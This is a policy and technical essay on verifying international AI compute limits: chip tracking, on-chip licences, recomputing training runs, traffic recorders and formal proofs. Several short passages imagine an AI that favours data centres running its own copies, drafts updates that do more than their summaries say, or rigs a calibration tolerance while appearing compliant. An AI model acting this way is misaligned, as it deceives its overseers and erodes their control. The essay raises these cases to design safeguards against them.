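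Industry lobbyists argue that compulsory checks would constrain American chipmakers. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, which carries an NBC News report, describes a letter from six shipment-tracking companies arguing that the Act would instead make the chipmakers more competitive. These six companies might well gain business from the law. Since the landmarks cost little, the dispute is probably about delays, paperwork and lost sales.

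Supporters respond to privacy concerns by saying that a ping needs to reveal very little. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that a ping can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page in support of the bill, adds that companies would prove where their chips are, and that inspections would suit sites with no outside connection. This is a good answer for a ping that sends only location, but a weaker one for a tool that also sends operating data to the manufacturer. The June text would also let the Secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

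The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. That overstates the protection, because the clause doesn't ban these features. It only says that the Act doesn't direct the Secretary to require them.

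The risk depends on what the location software can do. Recent AI chips can already sign attestation reports, so a function that only signs a random number adds little risk. Software that can also install updates or switch the chip off would be a much more attractive target. A specification can address most of the objection by requiring that the location software be unable to change how the chip works and that outsiders be able to examine its code.

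### Settings a reviewer should check

**Landmark density** determines how strict the acceptance limit can be. IAPS suggests that a few landmarks would be enough for each region far from the restricted countries, such as South America or Western Europe, but that parts of East Asia need one per major city. Qingdao in China is only about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if its limit is under 6 ms, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, or under 4 ms, assuming 300 km per ms. The total number of landmarks in a plan doesn't show whether such places are covered. If a team removes landmarks to save money and then raises the limit to stop the resulting false alarms, the check may fail in the places where smuggling is easiest.

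For each landmark, a reviewer should recalculate the **acceptance limit** from the distance to the nearest forbidden place, the assumed signal speed and the processing allowance. Any later change to the limit should have a second approver and an expiry date, because an operator might raise it during a network fault and forget to restore it.

Checks can be **frequent** because each one is so small. Pinging all 20.2 million chips once a day would take only about 234 pings a second worldwide. If checks happened only on the first of each month, the owner of the 1,000 chips could have time to move them, complete a 12-day run to the treaty's cap and bring them back. Checking at unpredictable times is better than using a fixed schedule.

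There is little reason to use **sampling** for pings, but it is necessary for site visits. An inspector can read a chip's serial number and challenge it on the spot, which helps show whether the chip is there or something else is responding with its key. If 50 of the 1,000 chips are missing, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. The inspector should draw the sample from the factory's register, because an owner's list could omit the missing chips.

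An owner whose chip **stops reporting** should face deadlines, perhaps three days to explain and two weeks to restore the connection or admit an inspector. The June text of the Chip Security Act refers only to "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism, so the final rule would have to set the specific deadlines. Owners should also declare the destination and arrival date before shipping a chip, and someone independent should witness the destruction of any chip they report as scrapped.

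A high pass rate can be misleading if it leaves out chips that didn't answer. If 900 of 1,000 chips answer and all 900 pass, a system that counts only replies will show a pass rate of 100%, even though 100 chips are unaccounted for.

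## Limits built into the chip

A location check may reveal that 100 chips are missing without stopping anyone from using them. A limit built into the chips could prevent that use, because each chip would work only while its user kept to an agreed rule.

### Licences that expire

The simplest limit is an operating licence, a signed message that lets a chip run for a set time or a set number of operations. A remote "off" command would be less reliable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. Blocking a new licence doesn't help the owner, because the chip stops when the old one runs out. If a state says it has lost 100 chips at sea, the licensing authority can stop renewing their licences, but it is harder to prove to a rival that nobody has secretly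 renewed them.

A 90-day licence would let the hall of 1,000 chips far exceed the treaty's cap before the next renewal. A licence for only the 5 × 10^20 operations per chip that the declared run needs would be much tighter. However, an owner could leave chips idle and save their allowance for later, so the verifier would also need usage reports.

Counting operations doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or serving customers. The authority could instead approve individual workloads, either by signing a particular training run or by giving permanent approval to a harmless task, such as answering questions with a model known to be safe. Permanent approval is risky because people may discover what a model can do only long after its release. The chip must also verify that it is running the approved workload, which requires much more than a counter.

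### The parts of FlexHEG

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a design for enforcing many such rules with the same equipment. Its guarantee processor would be small and open-source, so that outsiders could examine it more easily than the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The processor could then check the AI chip's work by repeating a random sample of its calculations and comparing the results.

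In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can block data or encrypt it so that only approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11%.

They favour putting the guarantee processor on the network card, which another company could supply, because it could be deployed sooner. But a network card handles only traffic that leaves the server or rack, while the chips inside exchange data over their own fast links. A rule that counts chips must therefore count every chip behind the card, or a rack of 72 chips could be counted as one.

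The secure enclosure surrounds both processors. Its wall might contain a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If they detect a break-in, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the AI chip, for example by setting thousands of tiny one-way switches in its circuits. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, anyone who took over those processors could destroy a rival's data centres.

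An enclosure around a single leading chip has to let air or liquid carry out up to 1,200 watts of heat without leaving a way in for tools. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but some of the chips inside will fail, and technicians will have to open it to replace them. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per chip.

Tamper evidence may be enough for a chip that only reports on past use, but a chip that enforces a limit has to disable itself before an intruder can remove the limit.

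### From a treaty sentence to a check

Suppose a treaty says that nobody may link more than 128 AI chips without approval. Scher and Thiergart use a group of this size to illustrate a limit on connections: the chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch how the chips could enforce it. With an invented limit of 1 megabyte per second on outside traffic, the check might work like this:

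1. The owner submits a list of chips that are to form a group. Each guarantee processor checks that the list has no more than 128 entries and that the other chips have the same list.
2. Each processor creates a temporary key and sends it, in encrypted form, only to the chips on the list. Any other chip that received the group's data could not read it.
3. The processors measure all traffic between the group and the outside, and hold back anything above the limit.
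4. If the owner tries to add a 129th chip, the processors reject the request and record it. This does no damage. If someone opens an enclosure, the chip inside erases its keys and can't join a group again.

One megabyte per second is enough for a group to answer questions in text, since 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second are only about 0.4 megabytes. Training across groups needs far more. The hall's 1,000 chips would form eight groups. If these groups jointly trained a model with 100 billion two-byte weights, each full exchange of updates would be 200 gigabytes. Ordinary training may need an exchange every few seconds, but at this limit each one would take more than two days.

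This depends on what counts as a link. The definition should cover every route data can take between chips, including ordinary networks and shared storage. If it covers only direct cables, the eight groups can train together without breaking the rule.

The limit also needs a time window. An honest user who loads a 200-gigabyte model doesn't want to wait two days, so Petrie and colleagues suggest averaging the traffic over several days. That allows short bursts at the start and end of a job. But a long window lets the owner save up an allowance and spend it all during one run:

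| Averaging window | Largest burst | Full exchanges possible in a 12-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 megabytes | 5 |
| 7 days | 605 gigabytes | 6 |
| 90 days | 7.8 terabytes | 38 |

With a seven-day window, the verifier gives up almost nothing. A 90-day window allows about one exchange every seven or eight hours, which is much closer to what training methods designed for slow links can use. The count must also stay with each chip when the chip changes groups, because the rule would set no limit if the count restarted with every new group.

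Even a perfectly enforced limit of 128 chips would not keep operations under the treaty's cap, because one group on its own would reach 10^24 operations in about 90 days. To make that take a year, the negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 32 chips. Petrie and colleagues define the limit by the group's total speed, which is better than counting chips because if the next generation were four times as fast, 128 of the new chips would reach 10^24 operations in only 23 days.

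Some models also consist of several networks, or "experts", that each handle certain inputs. Separate groups could train separate experts while exchanging very little data, and a guarantee processor could not easily detect that its network was part of a larger model. Petrie and colleagues expect that small experts would limit what the whole system could do. They suggest that regulators look for many similar training runs happening at the same time.

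A more direct rule would limit the operations behind each model. In Petrie and Aarne's design, every guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate count for each chip that has contributed to its data, and sends the log with any data it passes on. The recipient keeps the higher count for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000, but the log gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would need only about 30 megabytes.

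The operation count would be too low if the results of an earlier run were disguised as ordinary input data. Petrie and Aarne propose having an auditor vouch for outside data, or delaying its use. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations over successive runs would take about 30 months.

### Who may change the rule

If the manufacturer fixes the limit in the chip's circuits, nobody can change it later, whether to abuse it or to repair it. Faster chips and better algorithms will gradually make the limit too high. An updatable limit avoids this problem but gives a lot of power to whoever controls the updates. One update could raise the limit from 128 chips to 128,000, or reduce a rival's limit to zero.

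FlexHEG would divide this power among several parties, much as a two-signature rule does for enclave updates. The guarantee processor installs an update only when enough of them have signed it. If the rule is five of seven, any three parties can block a change, and any five can impose one on the other two. Major states may find that unacceptable, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concentrates on a version in which every major state or bloc must sign. No majority could then target one of them, but the state most willing to take risks would decide how strict the rules could become.

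An update can also change who signs future updates and how many signatures they need. Because one such update could transfer control permanently, it should need more signatures than a small adjustment to a limit. The reviewer should also ask how each party examined the code, because if all seven relied on the same AI model, their signatures may represent only one judgement.

Owners have little reason to install stricter rules, so each version of the rules would expire, perhaps after three months. If the parties couldn't agree on a new version in time, every chip would stop, and one party could use that threat to win concessions. The parties could let a majority extend the current version, but then some might publicly sign a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for their own data centres. To prevent this, chips could attest which version they run, and the devices that hold the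 signing keys could number every signature to make conflicting approvals impossible.

Another solution is to permanently guarantee users a minimum, such as the right to run anything on a small group of chips. This would protect users from abuse, but nobody could reliably fix a flaw in the guarantee.

A government that issued licences could shut down a company it disliked. A chipmaker with the only signing key could do the same to a competitor. An AI that administered the system could renew licences promptly for data centres that ran its own copies and find technical reasons to delay the others. It could also draft an update that did more than its summary described. Petrie and colleagues (2025) imagine some AI systems writing the verification software and others, with at least as much computing power, looking for faults. This check would be much less reassuring if both groups were copies of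 the same model.

Petrie and colleagues respond to the general worry about abuse by pointing out that governments can already control AI chips by allowing sales only to licensed cloud companies and requiring those companies to monitor their customers. But they acknowledge that rules built into the chips would make this power very easy to use.

States could avoid much of this danger by having chips report violations without preventing them. *International Security Applications* compares the two approaches with a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race, *p* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first would otherwise win. Keeping the agreement is the better choice when:

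*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only when *q* is above 74%. If *W* is 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Built-in enforcement may raise *q*, because a state that found a way around the limits would have a head start while its rival's chips were still restricted. With reporting alone, the rival could respond at once, but both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race.

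### From the design to the chip

None of these rules will work as intended unless the chips in the hall match the design that everyone approved. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, mainly in early design and manufacturing. Many parties may handle a chip after that. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German supply-chain study, covers outside design houses, foundries, assembly plants, equipment makers and end users. The main opportunities for a FlexHEG chip to depart from its design are:

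| Stage | Possible departure | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Someone changes the files after the review | Both sides compare the final files with the approved ones |
| Foundry | The factory adds or alters a circuit | Inspectors take apart randomly chosen chips |
| Assembly | Someone substitutes a different guarantee processor | Inspectors watch the assembly and test the finished device |
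| Delivery | Someone diverts AI chips before they receive a guarantee processor | The AI chip works only with the processor that the factory paired it with |

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study of threats from design through manufacture, finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends several layers, with the strictest checks on the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm, presumably including guarantee processors. It also proposes that neutral bodies carry out checks, because chipmakers keep so much secret. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting factories to confirm that they make only authorised designs.

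To check a finished chip directly, a laboratory takes it apart, photographs its layers with an electron microscope and compares the patterns with the design. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. One careful teardown might expose a change that the foundry made to every chip, but if someone altered only a few chips during assembly, a small sample will probably miss them.

AI helps read the microscope images, but designs are so sensitive that owners rarely share them for training. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) trains the image-reading model on artificial layouts instead. This model was more accurate than one trained on the few real images available, and its owner can share it with outside laboratories without revealing the design. The verifier then has to trust the image-reading model too, since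 it could hide a change by misreading a few circuits.

A teardown can't reveal a flaw that was already in the approved design, because the chip will match the drawings. This is a particular concern when AI helps with the design. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) warns that AI produces designs so quickly that checking them becomes a larger share of the work. It calls for a precise account of possible attacks at every stage that AI influences. It also says that defective data-centre chips get past factory tests at least ten times as often as the industry's targets allow. A guarantee processor that occasionally miscounted might therefore be mistaken for an ordinary faulty chip.

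### Whether rivals could trust the same chip

Rival states could design the chip together and make each side justify every choice. This would make a hidden weakness harder to insert, but the enclosure would still be a problem, because physical protection is much harder to prove correct than code. *International Security Applications* also considers using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device whenever their outputs differ. Each bloc would build its own enclosure, one inside the other. The extra cost might rise from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip. This two-bloc design works only if the designers, including any research AIs, don't collude.

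Each bloc could instead build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be strong. Letting each bloc build the other's guarantee processors would be dangerous, because a hidden flaw in the licence system could let the bloc that built them shut down the other's data centres.

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips, which they think would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centre, where they could remove the fast links between groups and monitor the slow ones that remain. For states that can't agree on a chip to trust, this may be the most practical way to enforce a limit on how many chips are linked together.

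## Checking what a training run did

A limit on the links between chips doesn't show what the linked chips computed. The owner of the hall of 1,000 chips has declared a run of 5 × 10^23 operations, and the verifier wants evidence that the stated code and data produced the finished model. A secure enclave could sign a statement that they did, but the verifier would have to trust the chip. Repeating the whole run would be a better check, but a verifier who did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Repeating a few parts that the prover can't predict takes far less computing power.

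### Repeating parts of the run

Training proceeds in many small steps. After any of them the prover can save a checkpoint, which contains the weights and whatever else the computer needs to continue. The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment, and anyone with the first checkpoint, the code and the data can repeat it. The check works like this:

1. Before training, the prover fixes the code, the settings and the order of the data, and gives the verifier a hash of each. The hashes keep the contents private but would expose any later change.
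2. During training, the prover saves checkpoints at regular intervals and adds their hashes to the record.
3. Once the record is complete, the verifier picks segments at random.
4. The prover loads the code, data and checkpoints for those segments into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster confirms that everything matches the hashes.
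5. The cluster repeats each segment from its first checkpoint, compares the result with the second, and reports only whether they agree.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) described a hashed record of training from which the verifier chooses steps to recompute. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) used a similar record to show who had trained a model, since a thief might have the weights but not the training history. Shavit later adapted the idea to check compliance with rules on training. This is harder because the prover knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on faking one than the run itself cost. The memory fingerprints in Shavit's design link the record to the chips in the data center.

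*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that provers could forge records that passed the early checks. Later designs leave the prover fewer choices. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data. Changing one character of the data changes both, so the prover can't adjust the data to fit a result it already has. Without such a rule, two different training histories might lead to the same model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that the model would then appear both to have trained on certain data and not to have.

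Choi and colleagues also test every segment without repeating its training. For a while, a model does better on data it has just seen than on similar data it hasn't, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data in its own segment. If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the test takes about 1.3% of the original computation. The effect grew clearer with size in language models of up to a billion weights, which is encouraging, although leading models are far larger.

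These tests can miss small additions of data, including data that plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input). The fixed data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts, which nobody knows in advance. Companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so a specification that covers only the earlier stage of training may leave out much of what shaped the model.

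Baker and colleagues suggest further conditions that a genuine run should meet, such as performance that improves with computation at roughly the usual rate. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) adds that each segment must start where the previous one ended and the last must end at the submitted model, though its own prototype does not check this. The verifier can do so using only the hashes. Without this check, the verifier might confirm that hundreds of segments are real and still not know whether they produced the submitted model.

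### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The same arithmetic applied to the inspection of tampered chips. It assumes that every false segment fails when the cluster repeats it.

| Segments checked | 10% of segments false | 1% false | 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
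| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the run. If the same share of segments is false, 300 checks work about as well with a million segments as with 10,000.

If the checks were cut from 300 segments to 30, a prover with 1% of its segments false would pass about three times in four. Someone who wants this cut can defend it as a 90% saving in computation that leaves the method unchanged, since the cluster would still repeat segments and issue reports, and honest runs would still pass. But the saving is small compared with the run itself. If the declared run has 10,000 segments, 300 of them make up 3% of its computation, and a trusted cluster of 50 similar chips could repeat them in about three and a half days. Repeating 30 would take about eight hours.

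Thirty checks might be enough if every violation that mattered had to falsify at least a tenth of the run, so a reviewer should ask what value of *f* the plan assumes, and why. If the checks really do take too much compute, it is better to shorten the segments than to make fewer checks. With 100,000 segments, 300 checks are just as likely to catch a 1% violation but repeat only 0.3% of the run.

Shorter segments require more checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by having the prover submit the record one stage at a time. The verifier selects segments from that stage, and the prover deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 for their small models. However, if the total number of checks is fixed in advance, the prover can tell when the last one is over. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection,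 so that the prover learns nothing about later choices from earlier ones. Deletion also prevents the verifier from returning to the old segments with a better test.

Sampling limits how much of a run can be false, but it can't rule out a single false segment. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find it only 3% of the time. Testing the finished model may not reveal it either. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tampered with the training of an image classifier to change its answers on ten chosen images. All ten changes worked, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

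### How close is close enough

Even an honestly reported segment may not repeat exactly, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, each addition rounds back down to 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

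An AI chip divides long sums among thousands of small processors, and different types of chip divide them differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same model on three types of chip and got different results, even with the same software, random seed and settings meant to make results repeatable. Some operations vary even between two runs on the same chip, and the differences can grow over many training steps.

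The trusted cluster therefore can't simply compare hashes of the results, which would differ even for honest runs. It measures a distance instead. Nguyen and colleagues define the error of a segment as:

*e* = (distance from the recomputed end to the claimed end) / (distance from the start to the recomputed end)

An error of 0 means an exact match. If the prover did no training in the segment and claimed that the weights did not change, the error is 1. The segment passes if *e* is below a tolerance.

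To set the tolerance, the verifier repeats segments that are known to be honest, takes the largest error and adds a margin. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the largest error by ten. Training their image classifier didn't repeat exactly, and this method gave tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84, depending on the verifier's own training run. In one test, the prover had computed only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

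A tolerance that is too generous is the hardest weakness to notice in this kind of check, because few people can tell whether 0.65 is a sensible number, while anyone can count the segments. Honest runs all pass, and the false-alarm rate may even improve. Suppose the tolerance lets nine out of ten false segments through. If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks catch the prover only 26% of the time, the same as 30 checks that detect every false segment they test. The report would still be accurate in stating that the cluster had repeated 300 segments.

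The tolerance can also become too generous without anyone deciding to relax it. If an engineer makes the segments longer to save storage, honest errors have more steps in which to grow, and recalibration produces a higher tolerance. Su and colleagues measured the effect on a language model with four billion weights. They made targeted changes to its training, each as strong as the check would allow, and counted how often the model's answer changed as intended:

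| Training steps per segment | Success rate under a distance check | Success rate under Su and colleagues' check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

Their own check compares gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. It uses the whole spread of differences because a single average could hide a large change to a few weights. They calibrated it on ten types of chip and used a margin of three. Using segments of 2,000 steps reduced storage from about 90 terabytes to less than 50 gigabytes. These results are strong, but they come from adapting existing models, often by training only a small part of them. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a full training run on thousands of chips.

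The method also assumes that whoever calibrates the check does so honestly. A research AI could get a high tolerance while appearing to follow the correct procedure, by taking its "honest" examples from an unusually noisy set-up. The calibration data should therefore come from the same hardware and segment length as the real check, and a separate team should be able to reproduce the tolerance. The team should also test the check on segments with 1%, 10% and 30% of the work missing, because they can't learn what it fails to catch from honest segments alone.

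Srivastava and colleagues avoid needing a tolerance. The trainer computes with extra digits and records which way it rounded in doubtful cases, so an auditor with a different chip can get exactly the same result. The parties can then compare hashes again. If the hashes differ, the parties can find where the runs diverged by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, which takes at most 14 rounds with 10,000 checkpoints. The approach worked on models of 23 million and 117 million weights. But the rounding records are large, and Su and colleagues calculate that the approach needs over 1,000 times as much storage as their own.

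### Recording what enters and leaves

Recomputation can confirm a declared run, but the same chips may also have done other work. A verifier can look for such work by recording the traffic into and out of the cluster, which needs no new AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford, April 2026) proposes a device for every data line between a cluster and the outside world.

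The device hashes the contents of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the contents. The verifier can later choose a hash and require the prover to load the matching contents into a guarded facility, where computers check whether a declared job explains them. The device also overwrites unused parts of each message and controls its timing, because the prover could otherwise hide information in either.

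Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because a passive optical splitter divides the light in the fibre into two copies. The prover gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier and can check that it contains only hashes.

The recording can reveal the results of secret work when they leave the cluster, but not the work itself. Results could also leave hidden in a model's ordinary answers if the later check accepts small differences between the original answer and the repeated one. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could in the worst case release about 40 megabits of hidden data a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Requiring an exact match would prevent most of this leakage. A forbidden model that stayed inside the cluster and sent out only short instructions would be much harder to detect.

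They expect a small team of engineers to be able to build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design is for clusters that answer customers' questions, and training needs more than this design provides.

### A design without a shared trusted chip

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, has published a reference architecture for a complete verification system that rival states could add to existing data centres. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks experts to find faults in it. The system should take weeks or months to install and preferably cost less than 1% of the price of the hardware it monitors.

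The traffic recorders work much as in the Oxford paper. The guarded verification facility stands inside the prover's data centre, so confidential data never leaves the site. It contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They all receive the same data through optical splitters and repeat the same work. A result leaves the facility only if all the systems produce it, and the prover and the verifier both see a copy.

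Repeating the work requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to examine fully. Each side therefore supervises its fast chips with a small, simple device. The device gives the chips the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a faulty or compromised chip can't copy it. The device itself then compares the chips' output with the claimed answer.

For the three systems to agree exactly, the prover must record the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has used such records to reproduce the output of a four-billion-weight model exactly on different hardware, though this was a finished model answering questions rather than a training run.

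Training is also harder to record than inference. Inference can run on a self-contained group of a few hundred chips with modest outside traffic. A training run may need a guarded boundary around the entire cluster, or recorders on the much faster links inside it. Recording everything on those links may be impractical, and engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work well enough there to take random samples. Anyone who describes this architecture as "ready to install" should specify whether that includes training.

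Both traffic systems, like recomputation itself, depend on physical security:

| Method | What it assumes | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation in a trusted cluster | Both sides trust the cluster, nothing leaks from it, and inspections would reveal tampering with the chips that made the record | Building a cluster that rivals trust and that can repeat work from specialised hardware |
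| Oxford traffic recorder | The recorded lines are the only way in or out | Monitoring the building for other routes, such as radio or power lines |
| MIRI architecture | Guards, cameras and sensors watch the people, cables, perimeter and stray signals, and inspectors examine random parts | Cheap shielding for many sites, and safe installation of the equipment |

The MIRI design is meant to keep hidden communication from the prover's servers below a few thousand bits a second, not to block every stray signal. At 1,000 bits a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The verification room needs much stricter protection because verifier-controlled equipment handles the prover's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room may hold only three racks, so guards can watch it closely.

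A small change of wording can weaken either traffic system. For example, "all data lines" might become "all customer lines", which would leave out the lines that technicians use for maintenance. Even then, the recorders would work perfectly, and every challenge about the recorded traffic might succeed. To catch the omission, a reviewer can compare the list of recorders with the building's cable plan, then have someone walk round the building to check the plan.

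### Finding undeclared compute

These methods cannot find a hidden data hall, because its operator submits no training record and its lines have no recorders. Finding one requires other evidence. Cankaya and colleagues state that undeclared hardware is outside the scope of their work.

**Chip counts** are the natural starting point. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, and Shavit proposes watching their production lines. Each wafer, the silicon disc from which factories cut chips, would have a recorded holder until the finished chips reached an owner in a shared register. The last recorded holder would be responsible for anything that went missing.

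The register would have to be extremely accurate. A hall of 1,000 chips holds about one in 20,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. If 1% of the 20.2 million were unaccounted for, someone who could connect them all could reach the treaty's cap in less than an hour and a half at the speed assumed here. A report that all declared runs passed should therefore also state how many chips are unaccounted for, because that number limits what the verifier can rule out.

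**Power use** can reveal extra work on known chips. If the owner of a hall declares a six-day run but the hall draws full power for 30 days, the owner needs to explain the other 24 days. The method is less useful for small violations. If the measuring error were 5% (an invented figure), a state with 10,000 chips could hide about 1.6 × 10^25 operations a year, or 16 times the cap. The MIRI draft suggests another way to limit hidden work, which is to fill the chips' spare memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable times. A secret job would then have nowhere to store its model. This memory check is still at an early stage.

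Power use also helps to find unknown sites, but mainly large ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them running at full power need at least 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone who can monitor the electricity grid. The hall of 1,000 needs about one megawatt with cooling, less than many ordinary factories use.

**Inspections** can confirm that registered chips are where they should be and that their logs match declared runs. Shavit calculates that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10^25 operations among ten million chips with 90% probability, within a month of its end. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The treaty's cap is ten times lower, so the same method would need about ten times as many inspectors. Random selection also covers only registered chips. To find unregistered chips, inspectors need the right to visit undeclared sites when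 they have a reason, such as a power reading, a satellite image or a missing shipment.

**Whistleblowers** may be the best source of information about a small hidden hall, because someone has to build it, supply it and repair it. The sampling formula gives a rough idea of their value. If 200 people know about the hall and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If an AI runs the hall and only 20 people know about it, the chance falls to 18%.

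## Formal verification of the code and hardware behind the checks

Chips, traffic recorders and trusted clusters all run on code, and one error in that code can defeat a well-designed check. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, had such an error in its update process, which could have let a chip run unverified firmware. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the flaw by reviewing the code, and that it was fixed before Anthropic announced it in December. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, because the program can keep running normally while breaking a rule it was supposed to follow.

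Tests show how code behaves in the cases someone tries, while formal verification can cover every case within the proved statement, including those nobody thought of.

### A proof about a counter

Suppose a chip has a licence for *L* operations and keeps a count, *u*, of the operations it has used. Before running a job of *n* operations, the chip checks whether *u* + *n* ≤ *L*. If so, it runs the job and adds *n* to *u*. Otherwise it rejects the job and leaves *u* unchanged.

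In words, the specification is that the chip never uses more operations than its licence allows. In symbols, after every possible sequence of jobs:

*u* ≤ *L*

The proof also needs a model, which is a mathematical description of the system. Here the model consists of the rule for accepting jobs and the fact that *u* starts at zero. The argument has two steps:

1. At the start, *u* is 0, so *u* ≤ *L*.
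2. If *u* ≤ *L* before a job, the same is true afterwards. Either the chip refused the job and *u* didn't change, or it ran the job, which it does only when the new count is at most *L*.

These two steps cover any number of jobs of any size, whereas a tester could try a million sequences and still miss the one that fails.

Engineers write such arguments in a formal language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A proof checker, a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, accepts or rejects each step. If a programmer had mistakenly let the chip accept jobs up to *L* + 1, step 2 would be false and the checker would reject it. The method also works for circuits, because engineers describe a chip in code before a factory makes it.

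### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

When a research AI recommends a threat model or estimates a completion date, the reviewer has to judge the recommendation itself. A proof may take great ingenuity to find, but checking it takes none. A misaligned AI therefore can't easily get a faulty proof about the counter past the checker, though it can still deliver a proof late or not at all.

The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof* (2026) describes a programmer who used this division of labour. An AI agent wrote a program that finds the overlap of two shapes, and a proof that it is correct. The programmer never read the proof. A reviewer has to read only 87 lines of specification and run the Lean checker.

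The approach works for proofs that nobody could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic researcher found with Claude in November 2026, is about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and said the next day that it had full confidence in the result.

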